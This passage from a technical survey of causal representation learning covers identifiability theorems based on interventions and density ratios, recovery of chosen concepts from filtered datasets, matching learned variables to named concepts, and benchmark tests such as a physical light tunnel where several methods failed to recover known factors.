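A classifier trained to tell which of the two catalogues a photograph came from has to estimate this ratio. If its estimate were accurate, it would recover brightness, even though nobody had labelled any photographs as bright or dim. With soft interventions, the ratio would also depend on size.

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, use ratios like this to prove a general theorem. The mechanisms can have any form, and the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function. For each factor, the researcher needs two datasets with different perfect interventions and must know that they share a target, though not which target it is. The ratio of the two new distributions has to rise or fall steadily with the factor. Shifting the average brightness satisfies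 this condition. Changing only the spread does not, because the ratio then has a turning point at the average.

The theorem also assumes that the number of factors is known and that the factors are "faithful" to the graph, which means that no two causal influences cancel exactly. Without faithfulness, one factor could affect another without the two being correlated.

If there are only two factors, the original data and one perfect intervention on each factor are enough. The difficulty is that we don't know which dataset goes with which factor, and a false model with the targets swapped might fit. To exclude this, von Kügelgen and colleagues compare the new distribution of the effect with its old mechanism, using the ratio

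r = p_new(brightness) / p_old(brightness | size)

The average of r is 1 both in the original data and after the intervention on size. Their genericity condition requires the average of some other function of r, such as r², to differ between the two datasets. They argue that this should hold unless the mechanisms and interventions are finely tuned to one another, which seems reasonable. They conjecture that a similar result holds for more factors, but proving it would require ruling out every wrong assignment of targets, of which there are more than 3.6 million with ten factors.

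Buchholz and colleagues avoid the need for pairs by assuming linear mechanisms with Gaussian noise. The log ratio of the probability densities of the original and intervened datasets is then a quadratic function of the factors, with the same low rank as in the sensor example. They prove that this determines the mixing function up to a linear transformation, which the linear method of Squires and colleagues can then resolve. They also show that the result fails for do-interventions, such as setting every lamp to exactly the same brightness, when the mixing is nonlinear. This may be because the photographs then cover only a small part of the range of possible factor values.

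They also trained networks to distinguish original data from intervened data. In simulations with five factors and 100 observed variables, this method achieved an MCC of 0.99, compared with 0.59 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. On computer-generated images of balls whose coordinates affected one another, its MCC was between 0.87 and 0.94. These interventions all shifted the mean of their targets. When the researchers changed only the variances, the nonlinear version of the method failed to recover the factors, even though the theorem covers that case. Training often stopped at a poor solution, which a proof of identifiability does not rule out.

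Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, also developed algorithms with guarantees. The algorithms use the score, which is the gradient of the log density and measures how quickly the log density changes with each factor. An intervention on a factor changes the score only in the coordinates for that factor and its direct causes. Two perfect interventions on the same factor give scores that differ only in that factor's coordinate. In the example with catalogues D and E, the difference is 1 for brightness and 0 for size. If we used size and the sum of size and brightness as coordinates instead, both entries would be nonzero. The algorithm for general mixing functions therefore looks for an encoder whose output can be used to reconstruct the data and has as few nonzero score differences as possible.

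This approach no longer requires knowing which datasets share a target or assuming faithfulness. For linear mixing, one perfect intervention per factor is enough, whatever form the mechanisms take. Soft interventions generally determine only the ancestors, but they determine more when the mechanisms are sufficiently nonlinear. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that, under linear mixing, the graph can be recovered for a large class of nonlinear mechanisms, including those computed by two-layer neural networks.

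The table summarises the main theorems. "All" means that the data determine the causal graph and every factor, up to relabelling and rescaling. "Graph" means that the data determine the graph, but each recovered factor may still contain some of the factors that surround it.

| Theorem | Mechanisms | Mixing function | Interventions | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian noise | Smooth, one-to-one | One perfect per factor | All |
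| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian noise | Smooth, one-to-one | One soft per factor, none noise-only | Ancestors |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any, two factors | Smooth, invertible | One perfect per factor, with original data and genericity | All |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any | Smooth, invertible | Two perfect per factor, in known pairs | All |
| Varici and colleagues | Any | Linear | One perfect per factor | All |
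| Varici and colleagues | Sufficiently nonlinear | Linear | One soft per factor | Graph |
| Varici and colleagues | Any | Smooth, invertible | Two perfect per factor, in unknown pairs, with original data | All |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Linear, non-Gaussian noise | Linear | As many varied environments as factors | Graph |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Any | Smooth, invertible | Groups of soft interventions on single factors | Graph |

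Even when we recover all the factors, we don't know their scales, so we can't use them to predict how many units brightness will rise if we make a lamp bigger. But von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the strength of each arrow doesn't depend on the scale. They measure this strength by cutting the arrow, feeding the effect an independent copy of the cause, and calculating how much the joint distribution changes. For size and brightness in the original catalogue, the strength is 0.74 bits, and it would be the same if the encoder had returned the exponential of size.

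### Fewer environments than factors

If each intervention targets a single factor, the number of datasets must grow in proportion to the number of factors. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) prove in *Beyond identifiability* that, in their setting, the number of datasets needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of factors if interventions can have several unknown targets.

In this setting, the mechanisms and the mixing function are linear, the sensors add no noise, and each intervention holds all its targets constant. The readings can then vary only in the directions that belong to the remaining factors. With six factors and four environments, we can hold each factor constant in a different pair of environments, since there are six such pairs. The factor held constant in environments 1 and 2 is the only one that varies in both 3 and 4, so the only direction of variation that those two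 environments share must belong to it. By the same scheme, eight environments are enough for 70 factors.

If the targets are unknown, we can infer them by counting how many directions each group of environments shares. This requires that, for any two factors, some environment targets the first but not the second, and another targets the second but not the first. Recovering the causal graph also requires original data at two noise levels, with a different ratio between the two noise variances for each factor. No method can improve on the logarithmic rate, because it is necessary even for a researcher who observes the factors directly and knows all the targets.

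The theorems in the table concern unlimited data. Lee and colleagues also give bounds for finite samples. With n observations of p variables in total, and at most r factors varying in any intervened environment, the typical error in the recovered mixing weights for a factor is at most proportional to

√(r log(pn) / n)

Halving this bound takes roughly four times as much data. An earlier bound for single-target interventions shrank only with the fourth root of n, so halving it took sixteen times as much. The new method also recovers the whole graph correctly with probability at least 1 − 1/(pn), provided that every arrow is strong enough. The required strength is proportional to the number of factors, so detecting equally weak arrows among twice as many factors takes about four times as much data. These results show how the data requirements grow, but they contain unspecified constants, so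 a biologist can't use them to calculate how many cells to measure.

### Who can intervene on a hidden factor?

In a simulator, we can change one factor at a time because we wrote the program. Jin and Syrgkanis object that outside a simulator the factors are unknown to begin with, so it is unclear how anyone could be sure of changing only one. They add that even someone who could might be unable to remove the influence of the factor's causes. Varici and colleagues give the example of a robot arm filmed by a camera, where the factors are the joint angles. An engineer can set one joint to random angles, but the range available to that joint may still depend on the other joints, which makes the intervention soft.

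An intervention with an unnoticed second target can produce a convincing but wrong factor. Suppose that catalogue E, besides having brighter dimmer settings, also contains lamps that are bigger by 1 on average. The logarithm of the density ratio between E and D then becomes

size + brightness − 1

A researcher who believed that only the dimmers differed would mistake this sum for brightness, although it responds as strongly to size as to brightness. Retraining the classifier would give the same result every time. The researcher could notice the error in this case because a perfect intervention on brightness should leave brightness unrelated to size, but the sum has a correlation of 0.71 with size in both catalogues. This check requires having recovered size correctly from other data.

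Squires and colleagues propose a more general check for the linear case. A single-target intervention changes the inverse covariance matrix by a matrix of rank one or two, so a change of higher rank means that the intervention had more than one target. In simulations with 2,500 samples, the check distinguished one target from two much better than chance. But it can miss a second target when neither target has a cause among the factors, because the change then has rank two, as it would for a single target with a cause.

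We can therefore still identify the factors when interventions have several targets, if the method allows for this and the targets vary between environments. If every drug that affects one process in a cell also affects a second one, no amount of data from these drugs will satisfy the condition that Lee and colleagues place on pairs of factors. At best, we could then recover the two processes as a block.

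All these theorems also assume that the mixing function stays the same. If the photographer used a different lens for catalogue E, the lens would not cancel from the density ratio, and the classifier could tell the catalogues apart without using brightness.

### Perturbed cells

Cell biology is probably the most promising application, because biologists already carry out thousands of interventions. Perturb-seq, for example, uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable a chosen gene, or to reduce or increase its activity, and then measures the activity of many genes in each cell. In Moran and Aragam's gene example, the hidden factors are gene programmes, groups of genes that act together.

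In the theorems, the target of an intervention is a hidden factor, so the biologist may know which gene she disabled and still not know the target. Disabling a gene completely might change a programme only slightly, making the intervention on that factor soft, or it might change several programmes at once. Squires and colleagues discuss the same issue for drugs, since their assumptions require each drug to disrupt one mechanism in the cell completely and leave the rest alone. They don't expect all drugs to be this selective, and suggest choosing those that are.

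They tried their method on 90,000 cells from a lung cancer cell line, in which biologists had overexpressed 83 mutated versions of the cancer gene KRAS. In a first test, they fitted a model to ten of the mutations and 100 genes, then generated artificial data from it. Their method recovered the model from these data, but the artificial datasets contained between 1 million and 100 million samples, far more than the 90,000 real cells. The artificial data also satisfied the method's assumptions by construction, so the test evaluated the algorithm without checking whether real cells satisfy those assumptions.

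The second analysis used all 83 mutations and the 83 most variable genes from a group that regulates cell growth. Several mutations known to drive cancer, at two positions in the KRAS protein, targeted factors with many connections and several descendants in the recovered graph. The researchers then calculated the factors' values for 589 lung cancer patients and found that five of the 83 factors were associated with survival, at a significance level of 0.1 after correcting for multiple tests.

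This agreement with known biology is encouraging but weak evidence that the factors are real. The practical version of the algorithm sets the number of factors equal to the number of interventions and gives every intervention a different target, so it would have returned 83 factors for any data. All 83 mutations affect the same gene, and many of them probably disturb the same processes. A mixture of the true factors can also predict survival. Squires and colleagues describe the output as exploratory.

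Methods for soft interventions may suit cells better. Moran and Aragam point to 2023 work by Zhang and colleagues that allows soft interventions and nonlinear mixing, and applies the method to Perturb-seq data. However, the graph is determined only up to ancestors unless one also assumes that it has few arrows.

A natural way to test recovered factors would be to predict what happens when a biologist applies two perturbations together. If the perturbations have different single targets, each replaces one mechanism, and the density of the combined data is

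p₁₂(x) = p₁(x) × p₂(x) / p₀(x)

Here p₀ is the density of the original data, and p₁ and p₂ are the densities after each perturbation alone. The formula does not include any latent factors. Varici and colleagues use the corresponding relation between scores to predict unseen combinations from the observed data without learning a representation. A model could therefore predict combined perturbations perfectly even if its factors were arbitrary mixtures of the true ones.

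## Can a few chosen concepts be identified without recovering every factor?

Many of the theorems about interventions require at least one dataset for every factor. A photograph of a lamp depends on the lamp's size and brightness, but also on the wallpaper, the camera and the time of day. Nobody has a full list of such factors, let alone a dataset for each. Someone who wants to measure only size and brightness may not need a dataset for every factor. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) choose a few concepts in advance and ask what data would determine their values, even if the rest of the representation remains arbitrary.

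### Concepts as linear maps

In their model, the data are x = f(z), where f is differentiable and never maps two different values of z to the same x. They assume only that the chosen concepts are linear in some representation, because researchers have often found linear concepts in trained networks, such as the sentiment of a sentence in language models. The coordinates of z need not be the true generative factors.

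The simplest concept, called an atom, is a vector a, and its value for an input is the weighted sum ⟨a, z⟩. If z consists of size and brightness, then (0, 1) is brightness, and (0.71, 0.71) is the coordinate a researcher earlier labelled "prominence". A concept with several dimensions is a matrix A whose rows are atoms. For example, "small dark red object" combines redness and size. The concept has the value b for every input that satisfies Az = b.

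The data consist of an unfiltered base dataset and several filtered ones. To collect photographs of bright lamps, for instance, an assistant estimates the brightness of each lamp and keeps those whose estimate is close to a target. People make mistakes in such judgements, so the model adds noise to the estimate. If p(z) is the base distribution and q is the distribution of the noise, the concept-conditional distribution is

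p_C(z) ∝ p(z) · ∏ₖ q((Az − b)ₖ)

The product has one term for each atom in the filter. The theorem assumes that q is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², but p can have almost any shape.

In the original lamp catalogue, brightness is 0.8 times size plus noise. If the assistant's brightness estimates have an error variance of 0.25 and the target is 2.5, the remaining lamps have an average brightness of only 2, because some were judged brighter than they are. Their average size is 1.6, even though the assistant ignored size.

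### Seven datasets instead of a thousand

As in several earlier proofs, the useful quantity is the log ratio between a filtered dataset and the base dataset. The base distribution and the unknown mixing function both cancel. For the bright lamps, this leaves

log [p_C(x) / p(x)] = constant − 2 (brightness − 2.5)²

Size does not appear because the filter multiplies the density by a function of brightness alone. The filter does change the average size, but only by selecting on brightness. A filter on several concepts adds one such squared term for each concept.

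The datasets must satisfy two diversity conditions. Let M be a matrix with a row for each filtered dataset and a column for each of the n atoms. An entry of M is 1/σ² if the dataset's filter uses the atom and 0 if it does not. A second matrix, B, contains the targets divided by σ², again with 0 for unused atoms. The conditions are:

- M has rank n, and there is a vector of weights v, one for each dataset, such that vᵀM = 0 but no entry of vᵀB is 0.
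- For any two atoms, some filter uses the first but not the second, and another uses the second but not the first.

Suppose we filter the lamps in three ways.

| Catalogue | Target for size | Target for brightness |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | none |
| G | none | 1 |
| H | 2 | 2 |

The weights (1, 1, −1) cancel the entries of M because each concept appears in H and in one other catalogue. Applying the same weights to the targets gives 1 − 2 = −1 for each concept, which is nonzero, so the first condition holds. If H's target were 1 for both concepts, its log ratio would be the sum of the other two and would add no information.

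Rajendran and colleagues prove that under these conditions, the data determine the value of every chosen atom up to relabelling, rescaling and a shift. We don't need to know which concepts each filter used. The proof has three main steps:

1. Each log ratio is like a hill whose top consists of all inputs that match the filter's targets. In a 1,000-dimensional latent space, a filter on two atoms leaves a top with 998 dimensions. By adding the log ratios of several datasets and measuring the top of the sum, we can count how many different atoms these datasets used, and from such counts we can work out which filters share an atom.
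2. Holding all the other atoms fixed, we compare the hills for one atom in different datasets, which gives the distances between its targets.
3. Any rival model that fits the data must now have the same quadratic log ratios. Differentiating them gives linear equations, and the diversity conditions ensure that these have only one solution.

For n concepts, the first condition requires at least n + 1 filtered datasets plus the base dataset, and these n + 2 datasets are usually enough. One concept needs three datasets: all the lamps, and two selections with different target brightnesses. Five concepts need seven, even if the latent space has 1,000 dimensions. Rajendran and colleagues also adapted the proof for the identifiable variational autoencoder, but this gave a weaker result that needs 2n + 1 datasets, or 11 for five concepts.

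They contrast the seven datasets with the roughly 1,000 that most causal representation learning would require. But those 1,000 datasets would identify all the factors, and often the causal graph too, while the seven leave 995 dimensions undetermined. 1,000 datasets are also not always needed, since by the counting scheme of Lee and colleagues, 13 environments could be enough for 1,000 factors if the mixing is linear and each intervention holds its targets constant.

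The simulations were much smaller. Rajendran and colleagues recovered two to four concepts in latent spaces with three to eight dimensions, using 5,000 samples per dataset. For each filtered dataset, they trained a classifier to distinguish its samples from base samples, and gave the classifier's last layer the quadratic form of the log ratio.

| Concepts | Latent dimensions | Mixing | R-squared | MCC |
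|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Linear | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 3 | Nonlinear | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4 | Linear | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 4 | Nonlinear | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8 | Linear | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 8 | Nonlinear | 0.94 | 0.87 |

An R-squared of 0.99 with an MCC of 0.86 suggests that the learned coordinates together contained almost all the information about the three concepts, but that individual coordinates still mixed them. The MCC is the more relevant score for someone who wants to name each coordinate. The results support the theorem on a small scale, but they don't show that anyone could find five concepts among 1,000 dimensions in practice.

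### What survives without interventions

Filtering by brightness is a form of conditioning, so it doesn't show what brightness affects. The table compares the filtered lamps with a catalogue in which random dimmers produce the same brightness distribution.

| | Filtered for brightness | Random dimmers |
|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 2 | 2 |
| Average size | 1.6 | 0 |
| Factors in the log ratio with the original catalogue | Brightness | Brightness and size |

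Anyone who treated the filter as an intervention would wrongly conclude that turning up the dimmer makes a lamp bigger.

Perhaps surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that the filter's log ratio contains only brightness, even though the filter disturbs size. The dimmers do not change size, but their log ratio contains it as well as brightness because they remove the link between the two. The filtered data are therefore more convenient for finding the brightness coordinate, and they are also easier to obtain. For example, hospitals that admit patients according to the severity of their illness produce such data without anyone running an experiment.

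The factor-to-feature claim can therefore still hold. If the theorem's assumptions are true, the recovered coordinate equals brightness, up to scale and shift, for each photograph, not just on average. If someone then replaces the lamp with a larger one of the same brightness, the coordinate will stay the same, as long as the mixing function hasn't changed and the original data cover lamps like the new one. Nobody has actually intervened, so this conclusion about an intervention comes from the assumptions about how the photographs and the filter work.

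Two of these assumptions are especially important. One is that the input determines the concept exactly. The network layer discussed earlier represented size exactly but brightness with an error, and the best probe for brightness was 0.4 h₁ + 0.5 h₂. If we applied the filtering method to that layer, the log ratio would be a quadratic function of this mixture, because it is the best available estimate of brightness. The method would recover the probe, including its direct response to size.

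The other is that the errors in the filter are unrelated to everything else in the input. Suppose the assistant is impressed by large lamps and judges brightness + 0.5 × size instead of brightness alone. The method will then recover that sum. The sum has a correlation of 0.98 with brightness in the original catalogue, but it rises by 0.5 when size rises by 1 and brightness stays fixed. More data from the same assistant would lead to the same sum, so we would need another source of labels, such as a light meter, to discover the mistake.

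Identifying the concepts doesn't identify the causal graph. A model in which size affects brightness fits the filtered catalogues as well as one in which brightness affects size. Rajendran and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that they don't usually think of concepts as variables in a causal graph. If the concepts are causal variables, recovering them reduces the problem to ordinary causal inference from observational data, which is still difficult.

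Some concepts aren't suitable targets for an intervention. We can filter lamps by prominence and recover that concept perfectly, but "raise prominence by 1" could mean making the lamp bigger, brighter or both, and these changes may affect the shade's temperature differently.

### Matching recovered variables to names

A researcher who filters data for a concept already knows which concept is being recovered. Methods that recover factors from interventions or auxiliary variables often return unnamed coordinates, so someone has to work out which concept each coordinate represents. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) does this matching with a small number of labelled examples.

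They start from a representation m₁, …, m_d that is already elementwise identified, and assume that each human concept is a function of exactly one of the learned variables:

cᵢ = Tᵢ(m_π(i)) + noise

Here π is a permutation that matches concepts to variables, and Tᵢ is a curve that converts the variable's scale into the concept's. Once π is known, finding Tᵢ is an ordinary regression. To find π, the researchers first turn each learned variable into p numbers, so that a regression can fit a curve, and then regress each concept on all the variables. They add a group lasso penalty, which tends to set all p coefficients of an irrelevant variable to zero together. They then choose the one-to-one matching with the largest total coefficients.

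For the linear version of the method, they prove that n labelled examples are enough if

n ≥ 64 k² s² (p + √(8pL) + 8L) / E², where L = log(d/δ)

In this formula, s² is the noise variance, δ is the permitted chance of any wrong match, and k is a constant that grows as the learned variables become more correlated. E is the permitted error in the coefficients, which must be less than half the size of the true ones. Because the number of variables, d, appears only inside a logarithm, going from 10 variables to 1,000 raises the required number of labels by about 80% when p = 1 and δ = 0.05. A second version of the method can fit a wider range of curves, but its guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows without limit.

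The guarantee holds only when the learned variables are nearly uncorrelated. Even in the simplest case, p = 1, the correlation between any two of them must be below 1/14, or about 0.07. Size and brightness in our catalogue have a correlation of 0.8, so the theorem doesn't cover them, although telling correlated concepts apart is the main reason for wanting a guarantee. In simulations, the method still made few mistakes at much higher correlations.

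Fokkema and colleagues then tested the method on representations learned from artificial time series with ten causal variables and from rendered images of objects with varying position, rotation, colour and lighting. The representations came from the identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) and two models that use changes over time, DMS-VAE and CITRIS-VAE. The table shows the share of wrong matches for the linear version of the method, averaged over 50 runs, and how well the matched variables predicted the true ones.

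| Data and model | 10 labels | 20 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels | R-squared with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series, DMS-VAE | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Time series, iVAE | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0.28 |
| Images, CITRIS-VAE | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0.44 |
| Images, iVAE | 45% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.48 |

A hundred labels were therefore nearly enough in three of the four cases. A baseline that trained a neural network for every learned variable predicted the true values somewhat better on the images, with an R-squared of up to 0.74, but took about 100 times as much computing time.

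The second row shows that a variable can be matched to the right factor and still capture it poorly. With 10,000 labels, every variable received the right name, but the variables explained only 28% of the variance of the factors they were named after. A match means only that no other variable is a better candidate, and all the candidates may be poor.

Labels have less influence here than in a probe or a concept bottleneck model. A probe can combine any activations that help it predict the label, which is how size gets into a brightness probe, whereas the matching method has to choose one variable for each concept. If the impressionable assistant labelled lamps by brightness + 0.5 × size, the brightness variable would still have the larger coefficient and would receive the right name. Choosing a single variable also avoids leakage, provided that the variables are separate. But all the variables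 must be recovered first, so the method saves labels without reducing the number of datasets that identification requires. The matching needs no interventions, although training the representation may. CITRIS-VAE, for example, learns from sequences with known intervention targets.

### Identified factors that mean nothing

Matching also assumes that a human concept exists for each factor, but Rajendran and colleagues see no obvious reason why one should. A dataset may have far too many true factors for people to name them all, and the names change over time. "Mobile phone" is a reasonable concept to look for in photographs today, but nobody had that concept a hundred years ago.

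A factor can be identifiable because of an arbitrary choice. Moran and Aragam describe an old solution to the rotation problem in factor analysis, in which the first measurement depends only on the first factor, the second measurement only on the first two factors, and so on. No rotation preserves this pattern, so the factors are unique, but they depend on the chosen order of the measurements.

Suppose size and brightness are independent with variance 1. One sensor measures size + brightness, and another measures brightness alone. If we list the brightness sensor first, the first factor is brightness and the second is size. If we list the other sensor first, the first factor is (size + brightness)/√2, which is prominence, and the second is (brightness − size)/√2. Each answer is unique given the order, but the second pair is the true factors rotated by 45 degrees, which identifiability was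 supposed to rule out. The restriction identifies the true factors only if the process that generated the data satisfies it.

Choosing the concepts first avoids meaningless factors, since a person has to understand a concept to filter for it. But we then find only what we thought to look for. A biologist searching for an unknown process in a cell can't filter for it, and may have to accept a factor that has no name yet.

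### Attributes that shift concepts

Filters and interventions both change the distribution of the concepts between datasets. Yi and colleagues treat them together in what they call concept modulation models, which have the structure

a → λ → c → x

The attribute a is a known property of each dataset, such as the catalogue, the dose of a drug or the gene that a biologist disabled. It determines a modulator λ, which determines the distribution of the concepts c, and the concepts produce the data x through a mixing function. All candidate models use the same rule to turn λ into a distribution, but they can differ in the mixing function and in how they assign modulators to attributes.

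The information about the concepts is in the attribute potential, which is the log ratio between the distribution for one attribute and the distribution for a reference attribute a₀:

Δₐ(c) = log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀)

If two models fit the data for every observed attribute, there must be a map τ that turns the concepts of the second model into those of the first, and their potentials must agree:

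Δ′ₐ(c) = Δₐ(τ(c)) for every observed attribute a

Proving identifiability then means showing that only harmless maps τ, such as rescalings, satisfy these equations. This step differs for each type of model, and Yi and colleagues mostly take it from existing proofs, so their framework organises known identifiability results more than it strengthens them.

Their main example is the exponential family

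p(c | a) ∝ q(c) · exp(⟨w(a), c⟩)

where q is a fixed distribution and w(a) is an unknown vector that depends on the attribute. The potential is ⟨w(a) − w(a₀), c⟩ plus a constant, so it is linear in the concepts. If the differences w(a) − w(a₀) point in enough directions to span the whole concept space, τ must also be linear, apart from a shift. If they span only some directions, the data determine the concepts only in those directions, again up to a linear map and a shift.

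For example, suppose that several shops choose their stock from the original lamp catalogue, and that shop a stocks lamps in proportion to exp(a × brightness). Shop 0 has no preference. In shop 1, the average brightness is 1 and the average size is 0.8. The potential is

Δ₁ = brightness − 0.5

As with the filter, size changes but does not appear in the potential, so we can recover brightness from these two shops but not size. If another shop preferred large lamps, the differences would span both directions, but the result would identify size and brightness only as a block, up to any linear mixture of the two. The theorem of Rajendran and colleagues identifies more from filtered data because squared terms, unlike linear ones, distinguish the directions of separate concepts.

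### Predicting attributes nobody has observed

Suppose we have data from shops 0 and 1 and want to predict the photographs in shop 2. Yi and colleagues prove that if two models agree on the observed attributes, they agree on a new attribute exactly when the equation for their potentials also holds for that attribute.

This doesn't follow from identifying the concepts. If w is unrestricted, shop 2 could have any preference at all, and no data from the other two shops would tell us which. We could know the brightness of every lamp perfectly and still be unable to predict the stock. We need an assumption that connects the attributes. If w(a) is proportional to a, then w(2) = 2w(1) − w(0), and the prediction is

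p(x | 2) ∝ p(x | 1)² / p(x | 0)

This gives an average brightness of 2 and an average size of 1.6. More generally, predictions extend to a new attribute if the potentials depend linearly on a known description of the attributes, and the new attribute's description is a weighted sum of the observed attributes' descriptions, with weights that add up to 1 (here, 2 and −1).

The description may include interactions. Suppose a biologist has ten drugs and can assume that they interact at most in pairs, meaning that the log density has no extra term for three or more drugs together. She then needs data with no drug, with each drug alone and with each pair, which makes 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 conditions. These determine the distribution for all 1,024 combinations. The earlier formula for combining two perturbations with different targets is the simplest case, with no interactions.

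Like that formula, the prediction for shop 2 uses only densities of the data, so success on unseen attributes is weak evidence that a model has found the right concepts. But if the prediction fails even though we estimated the densities well, the assumption connecting the attributes must be wrong.

The theory requires every attribute to leave all values of the concepts possible, so it excludes do(brightness = 2), which makes every other brightness impossible. We also can't use it to determine whether a new attribute works in the same way as the old ones. If shop 2 took a random selection of lamps and used dimmers to reach an average brightness of 2, its lamps would have an average size of 0, not the predicted 1.6.

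## How well do the methods recover known factors in practice?

A proof of identifiability doesn't guarantee that a method works in practice. To test whether it does, researchers need a system whose true factors they know, and they usually simulate one. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) point out in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* that most of these simulations follow the assumptions of the method being tested. Good results then support the theory but are little evidence of how the method would do elsewhere. Gamella and colleagues instead tested three methods on a physical apparatus that none of the methods' inventors had designed.

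### The light tunnel

The apparatus is a long chamber with red, green and blue LEDs at one end. The light passes through two rotating polarisers before it reaches a camera. A computer sets the brightness of each colour and the angle of each polariser, and these five inputs are the true factors. The outputs are the camera's images and readings from sensors for light, electric current and polariser angle.

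The mixing function is fairly simple. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of the LEDs until the camera overexposes, and the polarisers dim the light by an amount that depends on cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles. The dimming reveals only the difference between the angles, but reflections from the polariser frames form a halo that reveals each angle separately. To check that the images contain all five factors, the researchers trained a small network on 5,000 labelled images. On 500 new images, it predicted the factors with an R-squared of 0.976.

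Unlike most simulations, the tunnel has noise. The LEDs flicker and the sensor readings contain errors. The polariser angles also affect how strong the noise is, which violates the assumption in many theorems that noise is just added to the image. But the causal relations between the inputs are artificial, because a program draws the inputs from a structural causal model that the researchers chose. The experiment therefore tests the assumptions about the mixing function but not those about the causal model.

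The three methods represent different families:

- The contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues requires an intervention on every factor. It received 60,000 images, 10,000 from the original distribution and 10,000 from each of five interventions that shifted the mean of one factor.
- A multiview method from 2024 looks for the factors that two kinds of measurement share. For example, the images depend on all five factors, but the current and the first two light sensors depend only on the colours, so the method should recover the colours as a block.
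- CITRIS, which needs to know the target of each intervention, received a sequence of 100,000 observations, of which 80,000 were for training.

The table gives the average results for the contrastive method and CITRIS over five random starts. The last column is for a noise-free simulation of the tunnel.

| Method and score | Ideal | Real tunnel | Noise-free copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: MCC | 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
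| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: R-squared for the matching factor | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: highest R-squared for a wrong factor | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

On the real images, the contrastive method returned very different causal graphs from different random starts. CITRIS assigns groups of coordinates to factors, but its groups predicted some other factors better than the ones they were assigned to.

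The multiview method succeeded only in recovering the colours. With typical settings, its R-squared was 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue. When the shared factor was a polariser angle, the R-squared was only about 0.38. The theory would suggest the opposite result. The colour sensors violate one of its assumptions, because different colour settings can produce similar readings, while the reading of each angle sensor is almost exactly a linear function of the angle. The encoder for the angle sensor learned the angle, but the encoder for the images did not, although the same network recovered the angles with an R-squared of 0.993 when the researchers trained it on labels.

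### Failure without noise

Gamella and colleagues built the simulated copy to find out whether the noise caused the poor results. They used formulas for the sensors and a small neural network that generates the image from any five inputs. The contrastive method did much better on the copy, but the other two methods did about as badly as before.

The contrastive method's results are probably due to its assumption of a deterministic mixing function. Its theory can be extended to added noise, but its implementation doesn't account for noise, which makes it harder to detect which images come from an intervention. The simulated copy also smooths out some of the reflections around the polarisers, so noise is not the only difference between the two datasets. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would test this explanation more directly.

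Noise can't be the main reason CITRIS and the multiview method failed. Their assumptions may be wrong in some other way, or training may have stopped at a poor solution. Gamella and colleagues tried to rule out simple mistakes by rerunning experiments from the original papers, consulting the inventors of two of the methods, and searching over training settings. They couldn't rule out an unsuitable network architecture or too little data.

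Small decisions can determine whether a method works, which makes results harder to reproduce. In early experiments, for example, the contrastive method failed when the noise terms in the causal model had a nonzero mean, although a nonzero mean only adds a constant to each factor. The researchers also left out a step that CITRIS normally uses to choose between trained models, because that step requires the true factors. Leaving it out may have put CITRIS at a disadvantage, but someone using CITRIS on an unknown system couldn't perform the step either.

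After discussions with Francesco Locatello, who co-invented the multiview method, Gamella and colleagues clarified when different inputs give different images and corrected a statement about R-squared. They still report in the corrected paper that all three methods failed to recover the factors consistently. Other researchers have since used the data for different purposes. *CIDER-FM* (2026), for example, predicts a light sensor's reading from the LED settings, so it doesn't test whether a model can discover those settings from images.

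### Simulated scenes and physical systems

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides about 200,000 rendered images and 140,000 rendered videos of people, physical processes, robots and traffic. Its 24 scenes have between 3 and about 100 factors each. The table gives averages for three scenes: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and light refraction.

| Method | MCC | R-squared |
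|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true factors | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Changes between domains | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Sparse mechanisms | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Here, the data don't satisfy the methods' assumptions, by design. The method that relies on changes between domains needs 2n + 1 domains for n changing factors, but there were only four. The theory behind the contrastive and multiview methods guarantees only block-identifiability, so their low MCC does not contradict it. Their high R-squared suggests that they kept most of the information. When Chen and colleagues generated a version of the spring scene with enough domains, the domain-based method's MCC clearly improved. When they gave this method wrong domain labels in another experiment, its R-squared fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average.

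Factors were harder to recover from videos. Five methods, including the identifiable variational autoencoder, had an MCC between 0.17 and 0.25 on two scenes, one with falling objects and one with a robot. The robot scene, which Li and colleagues also used, has 57 changing factors. None of the scenes has sensor noise, so a method that did well on them could still fail in the light tunnel.

Some newer results are more encouraging. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents a method for factors with a few possible values. The paper reports that the method recovered the exact causal graph among four yes-or-no factors in a test on 10,000 simple images of balls, each reduced to 256 black or white pixels. The researchers specified the number of factors in advance.

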